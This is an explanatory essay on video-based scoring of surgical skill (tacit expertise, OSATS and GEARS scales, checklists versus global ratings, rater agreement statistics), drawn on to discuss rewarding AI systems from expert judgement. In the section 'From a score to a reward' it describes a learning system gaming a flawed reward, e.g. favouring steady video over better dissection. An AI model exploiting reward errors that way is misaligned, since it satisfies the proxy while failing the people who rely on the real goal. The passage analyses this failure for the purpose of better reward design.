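# What video-based assessment of surgical skill teaches about specifying rewards from tacit expertise

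## Surgical video scoring and the problem of rewarding unstated standards

Video-based assessment scores a surgeon's technique from a recording of an operation or a practice task. The recording lets other surgeons judge how the surgeon operates, which written and oral examinations of knowledge do not test. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related task when they train systems on the judgement of doctors, lawyers or other experts, because they too must turn that judgement into numbers.

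A urologist might watch an anonymous clip, a few minutes long, of a colleague's kidney operation and, with some confidence, score the operator's handling of tissue as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the comment box, she might write that the dissection was hesitant, delete that because the operator was in fact quick, and settle on "no major concerns, could be smoother". Another surgeon would probably agree with that comment, but a trainee could not use it to turn a 3 into a 4.

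Her mark depends on a tacit standard, one that an expert applies reliably enough to judge work but cannot fully put into words.

### What experts know and cannot tell

The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", in a passage that *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* examines closely. His example was that we can recognize the face of someone we know among a million others, but usually cannot say how.

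Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained the gap by two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of a whole that we attend to, such as the face, and subsidiary awareness of the parts that we rely on without attending to them. We may be unable to name what we know only by relying on it. Looking harder at the parts can make matters worse, as when a pianist paralyses himself by concentrating on his fingers. Polanyi still thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided that we then put it together again.

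Polanyi applied this account both to doing things and to recognising them. The urologist with the clip is using the second ability, which Polanyi called connoisseurship. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* illustrates it with wine tasting and the reading of X-rays. A good operator need not be a good judge of operating, so evidence about one ability is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

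In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used surgeons as one of his own examples, arguing that no set of diagrams, not even a thousand thin slices through the body, amounts to an experienced surgeon's understanding of how the organs are arranged. One could reply that if the slices, in the right order and at known distances, fix where everything is, then somebody has written the knowledge down and it only remains to read it. "Cannot tell" evidently covers several situations, three of which need separating.

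Some knowledge cannot be put into words. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) cites experiments in which a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, and therefore to describe. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the hardest cases involve the sense of what is acceptable that people acquire by belonging to a group. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work but, as far as anyone can now foresee, cannot judge how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable. The urologist's score of 3 looks like a similar kind of judgment.

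Other knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. Collins calls it "tacit for no deep reason", because the expert is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to hear. Such knowledge is common in surgery. *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework* reports that parts of an operation become self-evident to expert surgeons, who then leave out critical information when they explain it to apprentices. Training can draw out this information, according to *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, and so can systematic questioning. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American society of endoscopic surgeons, has two to four experts break filmed operations into phases and steps. The experts then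 watch several more videos together to identify the knowledge and abilities each step demands, and use these to produce a guide for interviewing other surgeons.

Other standards are written down but still take expertise to apply. Polanyi's example was the diagnosis textbook, whose lists of symptoms are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. Similarly, it takes experience to see whether a particular tug on a membrane violates "respect for tissue", an item on a common surgical form. *An Australian perspective of using video for the assessment of laparoscopic surgery* criticises many existing tools for loose definitions, and mentions a scale that runs from "very bad" to "excellent" for dissection around the gallbladder. Tighter wording would help, but on Polanyi's view it could never be enough, because somebody still has to apply it.

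Interviews will recover criteria that experts merely left out. They will not help with a criterion that only experts can apply, which requires better judges, or with one that no expert can state, for which a developer has to rely on examples.

Whether putting a skill into words helps also depends on who or what will use the words. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. No rider can use this formula, but Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might, which would make this part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that we can learn about the task of cycling from the robot, but not about how a human rider knows it. The objection seems right about knowledge, but it need not trouble an engineer, because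 a machine that marked operations as surgeons do would be useful even if it used a method no surgeon uses. The harder problem is checking the machine. Surgeons who cannot state their standard cannot inspect the machine's rule and confirm that it is the same one, so they can only compare its marks with their own.

### How a recording becomes a score

Recording is easiest when a camera is already inside the patient, as in keyhole (laparoscopic) and robotic surgery. When the American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons in the United States, tried out video assessment, it accepted only footage from inside body cavities to reduce the risk of a confidentiality breach. *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment* (Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, 2023) reports that 86% of the surgeons surveyed afterwards were concerned about barriers to filming open operations.

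Next, staff or software remove identifying details. Cheikh Youssef, Haram and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the digital operating room*, describe processing that cuts out segments that could identify a patient. Organisers usually also withhold the surgeon's name from the raters, because reputation can affect scores.

Experts disagree about what raters should watch. *Development of a robotic training curriculum for visceral and gastrointestinal surgical trainees* reports that an international panel agreed, with 73% support, that assessors should mark the key steps of an operation rather than the full video, because marking everything is not feasible. In *Validity of video-based intraoperative self-assessment by surgical trainees*, Balvardi (2021) cites the opposite advice from Fecso and colleagues, who want trained experts to watch unedited recordings for high-stakes decisions. She considers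 the evidence too limited to adopt that as a rule. The choice affects what gets assessed as well as the workload, because whoever picks the clips has already decided which moments count.

The rater fills in a form, often the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) or a related form. In *Real-time automatic detection of gynecological laparoscopic surgical instruments*, three experts watched videos of surgeons stitching the top of the vagina closed after removing the womb. They scored four qualities from 1 to 5 each, for a total between 4 and 20. The researchers averaged the three totals and used 12 as the line between proficient and non-proficient. They dropped the scale's fifth quality, autonomy, because the experts could not tell from a video whether another doctor was guiding the surgeon.

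Averaging scores across raters cancels some of their individual severity and quirks. How many raters a study uses depends partly on who is available. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* reports that a urology collaborative in Michigan recruited 24 surgeons to score clips of 11 colleagues removing part of a kidney with robotic assistance. At least three surgeons reviewed each clip, none reviewed their own, and together they produced 383 reviews. *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery* used seven raters drawn at random from a pool of twelve, each of whom had performed more than 500 robotic operations. Adding raters reduces the random error in the average, but it doesn't remove an error that all the raters share.

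Feedback is probably the best-established use of the results. Each surgeon in the Michigan project received a score card, the reviewers' written comments and a link to the clips. In the American Board's pilot, participants were to upload three videos and review six. The board approached 546 surgeons, and 274 actively participated. Of those who finished, 74% thought the comments would help their practice, although Pryor and colleagues caution that the participants had volunteered and earned education credits for taking part.

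The stakes are higher when video assessment is used for certification. According to Balvardi, Japan uses it to qualify laparoscopic surgeons, and a British programme required it of practising surgeons who were moving from open to keyhole bowel surgery. When the American Board's pilot appeared in 2023, the Board had never rigorously examined technique and relied on training programme directors to vouch for their graduates. The pilot paper proposed starting with a low-stakes exercise whose purpose was participation and feedback.

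Researchers compare surgeons' skill scores with patients' records to see whether higher-rated surgeons have fewer complications. Scores vary enough to make this comparison worthwhile. In one study of 17 practising surgeons that Cheikh Youssef and colleagues describe, they ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

### From a score to a reward

A reward signal is the number a machine-learning system is trained to maximize. The system produces an output, such as an answer to a medical question, and a scoring process gives it a reward. Training then adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely, and the cycle repeats, often very many times.

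Experts cannot mark that many answers, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the number in the experts' place. Developers can also write down criteria and have a model check each output against them, which gives a rubric reward. Either way, the number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers really want.

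Examination marks are proxies too, and nobody expects them to be perfect. A flawed reward does more damage because of what happens after the marking. Suppose that a score *S* is the sum of real quality *Q* and an error *E*:

*S* = *Q* + *E*

In an examination, the error *E* places a candidate slightly too high or too low, but it does not change the work the candidate has already done. Training favours whatever raises *S*, so a point gained through *E* counts as much as a point gained through *Q*.

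Suppose raters tend to add a point when the camera is steady, without noticing that they do. A trainee with a good camera assistant gets a 4 for work that deserved a 3, and the error affects only that trainee's score. A learning system that tries thousands of variations will find that steady video scores higher and keep producing it. If steadying the camera is easier than improving the dissection, the system may mostly learn to steady the camera.

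People also adapt to examiners, so the difference is one of degree. But this kind of training steers the system by the score alone, while a surgeon assessed with a badly designed form also has patients, colleagues and professional pride as reasons not to follow its incentives. Surgeons in the American pilot also had only three videos to submit.

### How the two fields correspond

Each part of the surgical procedure has a rough counterpart in AI training, and a gap can open at each.

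| Surgical assessment | AI training | Where a gap can open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an operation | Output of the AI system | What matters may lie outside the frame |
| Rating form | Rubric | No item may name the quality that counts |
| Surgeon who rates | Human or model judge | Judges may share a bias |
| Averaged score | Reward | One number hides why a performance earned it |
| Patient outcome | Real goal | Much besides the performance affects it |

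The patient outcomes in the last row are closer than ratings to what everyone wants, but they are a noisy measure of the surgeon's contribution. Recovery also depends on how ill the patient was and on the nursing afterwards, so a patient can do badly after a fine operation or well after a clumsy one.

The table has no row for the learner because the comparison fits poorly there. The surgeon had trained for years before anyone scored the clip, whereas the scores partly shape an AI system.

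### The argument in five claims

Someone who proposes to reward an AI system on expert judgement, and who points to surgery as a precedent, needs five claims to hold:

1. Experts recognise quality that they cannot fully describe.
2. Their judgements agree enough to make one signal.
3. That signal tracks what is really wanted.
4. A cheaper stand-in (written criteria, a crowd, a model) preserves it.
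5. It survives when a learner trains to maximise it.

Claim 1 is the reason to consult judges at all. If surgeons could write down the whole standard in terms anyone could apply, a developer could use that text instead of consulting them.

Claims 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Some agreement among raters is necessary, because disagreement obscures any link between their scores and patients' recovery. But surgeons trained by the same teachers might agree closely on a style of operating that does patients no particular good, so agreement is not enough.

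Claim 4 depends on what the crowd or model standing in for surgeons is responding to. It could match surgeons' marks by responding to something that usually accompanies good operating, such as speed, but the match would last only as long as speed and good operating went together.

Claim 5 needs a different kind of evidence from the other four. Researchers can examine those four on a fixed collection of videos, because a score can't change an operation that is already over. When the score is used in training, it helps determine the later performances that will be judged.

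## Writing the standard down in checklists and rating scales

The most direct way to find out whether surgeons can state their standard is to have them write it down, then test whether the written version works without them. A group in Toronto made the best-known attempt in the 1990s. They adapted the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical students move through a circuit of short, timed stations, to assess operating. In their version, OSATS, trainees perform a set task at each of six stations, on a live animal or a bench model.

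The examiner fills in two forms, which Moorthy, Munz and colleagues (2003) describe in *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery*. One is a checklist written for the particular task, a list of specific actions that the examiner marks as done or not done. The other is a global rating scale, on which the examiner grades seven broad qualities from 1 to 5, whatever the task:

- respect for tissue
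- time and motion
- instrument handling
- knowledge of instruments
- use of assistants
- flow of operation and forward planning
- knowledge of the specific procedure

Only levels 1, 3 and 5 have short descriptions. For time and motion, a 1 means "many unnecessary moves", a 3 means "efficient time and motion, but some unnecessary moves", and a 5 means "economy of movement and maximum efficiency". A rater who wants to give a 4 has to work out what lies between 3 and 5.

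The global scale transfers easily because nobody has to rewrite it for a new operation. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies that had used both checklists and global scales on simulated tasks. Thirteen used the OSATS global scale almost unchanged, and another 14 used it as the starting point for a new scale.

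Similar scales cover operations done through a camera. The Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS) has five domains: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. The equivalent for robotic surgery, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), replaces tissue handling with force sensitivity and adds control of the robot, making six domains. Raters score each GEARS domain from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. Some studies leave out autonomy, so the total is between 5 and 25.

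### One clip scored twice

A two-minute clip might show a trainee closing a cut in a length of pig bowel. A checklist for the task might have eight items: grips the needle behind its midpoint, enters the tissue at a right angle, follows the needle's curve, takes equal bites on both sides, spaces the stitches evenly, ties square knots, trims the ends, and leaves no gap. The trainee does all eight and scores 8 out of 8.

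But he also regrips the needle three or four times before each bite, and his forceps leave crush marks along the edge of the bowel. A surgeon using the global scale might give him 2 each for respect for tissue, time and motion, and instrument handling, for a total of 6 out of 15 on the three items that such a short clip can show.

Neither score is a mistake. The surgeon went wrong in how he did the listed things and in what he did between them. Adding an item to the list, such as "regrips the needle no more than once per stitch", would catch only this kind of clumsiness, and it would penalise a surgeon who regripped because the tissue had shifted.

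A surgeon can also score worse on the checklist than on the rating scale. An experienced surgeon who closed the same cut with one continuous stitch might lose checklist marks for the missing knots but still earn 5s for handling on the rating scale.

### Judgement inside the wording

The descriptions on the global scale leave a good deal to the rater's judgment. To spot "unnecessary moves", she has to know which moves this piece of tissue required, and the form cannot specify them. The same is true of "unnecessary force" and "inappropriate use of instruments", which describe level 1 of respect for tissue. The wording still draws raters' attention to damage and wasted movement and helps them rank performances, but like Polanyi's diagnosis textbook, it is no use to someone who has not yet learned to apply it.

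One option is to replace a word like "unnecessary" on a rating scale with a measurement. Moorthy and colleagues describe a device from Imperial College London with sensors on the backs of the surgeon's hands, which records the number and speed of movements, the distance the hands travel and the time taken. Skilled laparoscopic surgeons make fewer movements along shorter paths. The device works without a judge, but it counts all moves rather than only unnecessary ones, so a careful second look at a blood vessel adds to the total just as a fumble does.

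Some checklist items have the same problem. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) includes a full checklist for open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The examiner awards a point for each step "done correctly". Almost anyone with a ruler could mark "make vertical incision (1.5-2.5 cm)", but only someone who knows the operation can mark "prepare patient" or "correct patient position", because those items don't define what counts as correct.

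### What surgeons' ratings add to a checklist

The Toronto group's first results suggested that surgeons' overall impressions capture part of the standard that a checklist misses. Martin and colleagues (1997), in *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, put 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) through parallel examinations, one on live animals and one on simulations. Global ratings separated the residents by level of training in both formats, while checklist scores did so in neither.

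Twenty residents across three levels is a small sample, though. The live-animal result is almost exactly at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and with so few people a checklist could fail to separate the levels by chance.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) ran a larger, better-designed test. Fifty-three residents with one to six years of training went through eight 15-minute stations of simulated general surgery. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global scale, while another completed only the global scale, so the researchers could see whether completing a checklist first improved the global rating.

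The researchers first measured how consistent each resident's scores were across stations. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect, the checklists reached 0.79, the global ratings alone 0.85, and the global ratings made after a checklist 0.89. They then used the scores to predict each resident's years of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation, and adding the same examiners' global ratings raised that to 71%. The researchers concluded that expert global ratings were more reliable across stations and more valid than checklists, and that using a checklist first did not improve the global ratings.

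The extra 13 percentage points are the best evidence here for claim 1, that experts recognise more than they have managed to describe. The surgeons at each station evidently responded to something related to experience that the checklist missed.

An examiner who knows or guesses that a resident is in her fifth year may rate her higher for that reason alone. Regehr and colleagues' results partly address this concern, because they found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished work.

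Checklists did even worse in physicians' examinations. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared medical students, residents and experienced family doctors as they interviewed simulated patients. The experienced doctors earned the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that they recognised the problem early and asked fewer questions, while the checklist gave a mark for each one.

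This became a standard argument against checklists, and Wood and Pugh think people have relied on it too heavily, since it came from just two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years. At 13 stations, scores rose equally with training on checklists and rating scales. Only one station fit the argument, with scores rising on the rating scale but staying flat on the checklist.

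Ilgen and colleagues reach a similarly mild verdict from their 45 studies, which covered 1,819 trainees. They pooled three kinds of reliability:

| Consistency between | Global scales | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well with either form. The low figure for checklist items comes from only four studies and is very uncertain. The high figure for global items could also come from raters forming one overall impression and marking every item to match. The gap between stations is more certain. Ilgen and colleagues suspect it is at least partly due to each station having its own checklist, whereas the global scale usually stayed the same. Both forms usually separated levels of training about equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the global scale.

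The review also gives a reason to doubt that global scales measure anything extra. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.76. Because of rater error, two forms with rater reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.81 could hardly correlate above about 0.8 even if they measured exactly the same thing, which leaves little room for a quality that surgeons see and checklists miss. However, the same person filled in both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, so one impression may have influenced both scores and made the forms look more alike than they are. Regehr and colleagues also had the same examiner fill in both forms, and the global rating still added something to the checklist.

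The choice of checklist items also matters. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations in which lists restricted to findings that separate one diagnosis from another gave more generalisable scores than lists that covered everything. So part of the apparent limit of checklists was probably a fault of long, indiscriminate ones. An expert still has to decide what to leave out to make a good short list.

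The evidence supports a modest version of claim 1. In at least some examinations, the checklists surgeons wrote missed something that surgeons could see, but nobody has shown that a better checklist would miss it too.

### What surgeons leave out when they explain

Writing better checklists requires a better source than surgeons' own explanations, because surgeons leave out what has become self-evident to them. Researchers at the University of Southern California measured how much surgeons leave out by using cognitive task analysis, a structured interview method that draws out the steps and decisions in a task.

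Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons each teaching a colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards gave them a second chance to describe the procedure from memory. An interviewer then went through the recordings and asked each surgeon probing questions about the decisions behind their actions. The team used the answers to list 26 essential steps and a set of decision points, and checked the original teaching against both.

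| Share mentioned while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decision points | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Even the most thorough expert left out more than half of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to automation, meaning that with years of practice the steps run together and experts lose conscious access to them.

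A second study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), reports that three experts teaching cricothyrotomy omitted on average 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they recalled 44% of the 46 items on the full list without prompting and 66% with prompting.

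The rise from 44% to 66% counts against the view that the missing knowledge can't be put into words. A good question was enough to recover about ten more items, so those were tacit only in Collins's shallow sense. The remaining third of the list, which came from other surgeons, is harder to interpret. When one surgeon names a step and another does not, the second may have forgotten it or may never do it.

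In *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) found that even for basic skills such as simple kinds of suturing, only 30% to 48% of the steps were common to all three surgeons they interviewed. Some of the "omissions" in these studies are therefore probably differences in technique. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard for a complete colonoscopy and relied on three surgeons from their own institution.

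Novices can learn from what the interviews recover. Campbell and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons about cricothyrotomy, built a lesson from their answers, and randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to that lesson or the usual one. Surgeons who did not know which lesson each trainee had received then watched them operate on a model. The group with the new lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14.

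The improvement is real, but the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson, so the new group had in effect been taught what the checklist scored. A mean of 17.75 out of 19 also leaves very little room to distinguish competent performances from excellent ones.

The interviews take a lot of time, roughly 30 hours of work for the colonoscopy study. They also have a limit that more hours might not remove. For example, one decision point for colonoscopy is "Determine how much you can push without causing harm." The interviewer has drawn out a decision that a surgeon might never have thought to mention, and a trainee who reads it learns that there is a judgment to make, but not how much pushing is too much.

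### Narrower questions

Designers of assessment forms have tried to deal with vague wording by asking raters narrower questions than "how good was this?". Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, counted 41 different video tools across 55 studies. Global scales appeared in 21 of the studies, procedure-specific tools in 31, error-based tools in six and artificial intelligence in three.

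A procedure-specific tool scores the key steps of one operation separately. Most surgical training programmes in Britain use a version called procedure-based assessment in the operating theatre. In *Evaluation of procedure-based assessment for assessing trainees' skills in the operating theatre* (2011), supervisors and independent assessors completed 749 assessment forms across 348 operations.

Criteria can be worded much more precisely when they name the operation. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* includes a table with the example of inserting ports, the tubes through which keyhole instruments pass. The table defines a good process as perpendicular insertion with the tips in view throughout, which a rater can mostly check by watching the video. It defines a good result as one that provides "optimal triangulation for procedure",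 which still requires the rater's judgement.

The framework also shows how much work such a form takes. After the first experts have broken the operation into steps, the designers typically interview more than 15 surgeons. The surgeons then vote in repeated rounds on whether each step is mandatory, optional or prohibited, with a recommended threshold of 70% agreement. A step that only some good surgeons take can be marked optional, which deals with the differences in technique that Yeung and colleagues found.

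Next, a wider group (nearly 200 people in one earlier project) rates the importance and difficulty of each step, and a pilot group thinks aloud while scoring real footage. The suggested timings add up to 16 to 20 months for one operation, before any rater training. Even then, the two societies say that qualitative ideas of good surgery still have to be turned into numbers a computer could use.

Other tools count errors instead, on the theory that faults are easier to identify than quality. *Error rating tool to identify and analyse technical errors and events* (Bonrath, Zevin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Generic Error Rating Tool, which sorts errors by nine kinds of task, such as suturing or cutting, and four kinds of fault: too much force or distance, too little force or distance, a wrongly oriented instrument or plane of dissection, and inadequate visualisation.

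Two observers applied it to 25 unedited recordings of gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. They agreed closely on the number of errors, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90. They found a median of 35 errors but only three injuries per operation. Surgeons with higher OSATS scores made fewer errors. When joining two sections of small bowel, for example, high scorers made a median of 5 errors and low scorers made 10.

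Counting errors still depends on a standard in the rater's head. The tool's users define an error as the smallest deviation from the intended course of the operation, and a recording does not show what the surgeon intended. *Characterising 'near miss' events in complex laparoscopic surgery through video analysis*, a follow-up by Bonrath, Gordon and Grantcharov (2015), shows the difficulty. Two raters independently reviewed 66 minor injuries from the recordings of 38 operations. They agreed almost perfectly about what the injury was (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but less well about which error had caused it (0.79). In eight cases they differed over the kind of fault, sometimes over whether the surgeon had used too much force or too little.

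Raters can see torn tissue fairly easily, but identifying the fault that caused it takes interpretation, even for specialists choosing from a handful of options on a form. Counting errors also gives harmless and dangerous slips equal weight unless someone with expertise weights them differently.

The narrowest judgment a rater can make is whether the surgeon was safe. *Global assessment of surgical skills (GASS)* (2023) describes a form for laparoscopic surgery with six items, each rated "poor–unsafe", "adequate–safe" or "good–safe". Four surgeons tried it, and their agreement on the six items ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, slightly below the 0.96 to 1.00 they reached with GOALS. Raters can agree more easily when most performances are rated safe, and here economy of motion, the item most often rated unsafe, received that rating 9.2% of the time.

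It is a little odd that wasted movement is the most common danger. The wording may explain this, because a single box combines a judgement of skill with a judgement of safety. A rater who thinks a surgeon's movements are clumsy but harmless has no box to tick. The form also doesn't separate the very good from the exceptional, since both get "good–safe". That may be fine for deciding whether a trainee can operate alone, but it doesn't show a good surgeon how to improve.

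### When a checklist is the better choice

The strongest argument for checklists is that people can act on them. A trainee who loses a point on Campbell and colleagues' list for not checking the carbon dioxide monitor knows what to do next time, while one who gets a 3 for respect for tissue on a rating scale does not.

Checklists also demand less of the rater. Ilgen and colleagues point out that checklists give people less familiar with a task a step-by-step outline of what to look for, and may reduce the training raters need, though the evidence on that is thin. Checklists are also easier to audit. If a surgeon disputes a mark, both sides can go to the point in the recording where the step should have happened. Auditability matters a good deal when the score decides certification, and it is one reason rubric rewards appeal to AI developers.

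Safety is another reason to use checklists. A fluent operator who forgets one essential step may still score well on seven broad qualities, but a checklist records the omission. Regehr and colleagues found that completing a checklist did not improve the global rating as a measure of overall skill, but that is no reason to stop checking for essential steps.

A checklist's yes-or-no marks, however, don't record how well the surgeon performed each step, and a long list can reward thoroughness over competence. Every new task also needs a new list and fresh evidence that the list works. Checklists are less objective than they look, too. Ilgen and colleagues note that writing one often takes subjective judgement, so the expert's opinion enters before the examination instead of during it. Whether that is an advantage depends on how predictable the task is. Experts can decide most of what matters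 in advance for a short emergency procedure with a fixed sequence, but not for a long dissection through unfamiliar anatomy, where a global scale at least lets the rater respond to what happened.

But the good results for global scales come mostly from expert raters. Regehr and colleagues recommend the scales specifically for use by experts, and physicians supplied the ratings in 34 of the 45 studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed. Anyone who gives the same seven items to a different kind of judge, human or machine, has to test them again with that judge.

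## How far expert raters agree

The global scales did well in those studies when experts did the rating. Claim 2 is that an expert's mark can serve as a measurement only if another expert would have given much the same one. Two surgeons can disagree about how to rank several performances, or they can rank them identically but give them different marks. Researchers often check only the ranking and report the result as agreement.

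### The same order, different marks

Suppose two surgeons score four clips for respect for tissue:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between their scores is 1, the highest possible, because B's marks rise exactly in step with A's. Yet their exact agreement is 0, because they never give a clip the same mark. Correlation measures association, meaning how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether the scores match.

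Cohen's kappa measures matching and corrects it for luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters give the same mark, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would match if each gave their usual mix of marks at random. In the example, *p*ₒ is 0. Each rater gives a 2 in a quarter of cases, and likewise a 3 and a 4, so they would match by chance in 3 × 1/16 of cases, or about 19%. Kappa is therefore −0.23, which means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

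That seems too harsh, since A and B plainly see the same differences between the clips. In its basic form, kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5, so it suits yes-or-no items and pass/fail decisions better than a five-point scale.

For scales, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances. The version for a single rater and absolute agreement is:

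ICC = *V*(performances) / [*V*(performances) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error)]

Each *V* is a variance. In the example, differences between clips contribute 1.67, B's generosity contributes 0.5, and residual error contributes 0. The ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, or about 0.77.

Another version of the ICC leaves out the term for raters and gives 1 for the same eight marks. A further version applies to the average of several raters' marks and is usually higher than the single-rater figure. "ICC" could therefore mean quite different things in a paper that doesn't name the version.

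The ICC also depends on how much the performances vary. If A had given 2, 3, 2, 3 and B had given 3, 4, 3, 4, they would still be one point apart every time, but the ICC would fall to 0.40 because the performances would differ less relative to that gap. A study that mixes medical students with senior surgeons will get a high ICC more easily than one that compares colleagues of similar skill. The same caution applies to a reward, because training often involves choosing between outputs of nearly equal quality.

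Raters can rank recordings in nearly the same order and still give them different scores. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, two raters scored ten practice recordings with OSATS. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.954 but differed by 2.1 points on average.

### When a harsh rater does no harm

A constant gap between raters doesn't affect a comparison when the same rater scores everything being compared. If rater B always gives one point more than rater A, but B marks every candidate for a prize or both answers in a pair, the ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if A and B both score everything and the organiser averages their marks.

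A gap between raters matters when they score different performances. If rater B scores a point higher than rater A, B's trainee will come out a point ahead of an equally good trainee scored by A. A fixed pass mark is a problem even with a single rater, because a generous rater will pass people whom a harsh one would fail.

*Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that one reviewer's OSATS scores for gallbladder surgery averaged 3.75 and another's 4.26. With a pass mark of 4, the average performance would have failed with the first reviewer and passed with the second. Their scores did not differ significantly on the part of the form written specifically for that operation.

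An organiser can correct a constant gap between raters by subtracting each rater's average, if every rater has seen a similar mix of performances. Subtraction does not help when a rater is harsh only about certain things, such as slow dissection, because this selective harshness changes the order of the performances as well as their marks.

### What the published figures amount to

The largest review of the evidence is *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill* (Groenier, Brummer and colleagues, 2019). It covers 247 documents published through 2016, with 491 estimates of inter-rater reliability. For high-stakes decisions, such as whether a resident may progress or a surgeon may keep a licence, Groenier and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.90, measured by agreement rather than association. Only 14% of the estimates met both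 conditions.

About half of the 420 estimates examined closely used unsuitable statistics, either ordinary correlations or Cronbach's alpha, both of which measure association. Reporting was also poor. Nearly two-thirds of the documents did not make clear whether the raters were trained, and 78% gave no clear measure of statistical uncertainty.

Only 14 documents gave enough detail to pool. The pooled proportion of matching marks was 0.84, and the pooled kappa was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89), which many people would call good. The kappa is weak evidence about scales like OSATS, because it comes from seven documents, only three of which used rating scales. Groenier and colleagues could not pool ICCs, the statistic researchers use most for rating scales, because they knew of no way to calculate the standard error of the right version.

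Pass/fail decisions and similar judgements had the highest pooled proportion of matches (1.0) and the lowest kappa (0.61). Each figure comes from a separate pair of documents, so the contrast could be a coincidence. It would also be expected when nearly everybody passes, because raters then often match by chance.

A reliability threshold of 0.90 is easier to judge when converted to points. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the typical error in one candidate's score is 10 × √(1 − reliability), which is about 3 points at 0.90, 5.5 at 0.70 and almost 8 at 0.40. An error of 8 points would put many candidates on the wrong side of a pass mark, although it might not matter much in a feedback session. Groenier and colleagues accept that plenty of evidence supports using these forms for feedback.

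Other researchers set the minimum reliability for high-stakes use at 0.80. Published inter-rater reliabilities for the OSATS global scale range from 0.64 to 0.72, below both thresholds.

Agreement on real operations can be lower still. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?* (Gates, Krumm and colleagues, 2024), nine faculty surgeons watched six filmed general surgery operations and rated each resident on several one-question scales covering performance, autonomy and how far they would trust the resident to work unsupervised. Single-scale ICCs for absolute agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.47. The sample of operations was small, and the form may explain part of the difference, because one question collects less information than the several items of OSATS.

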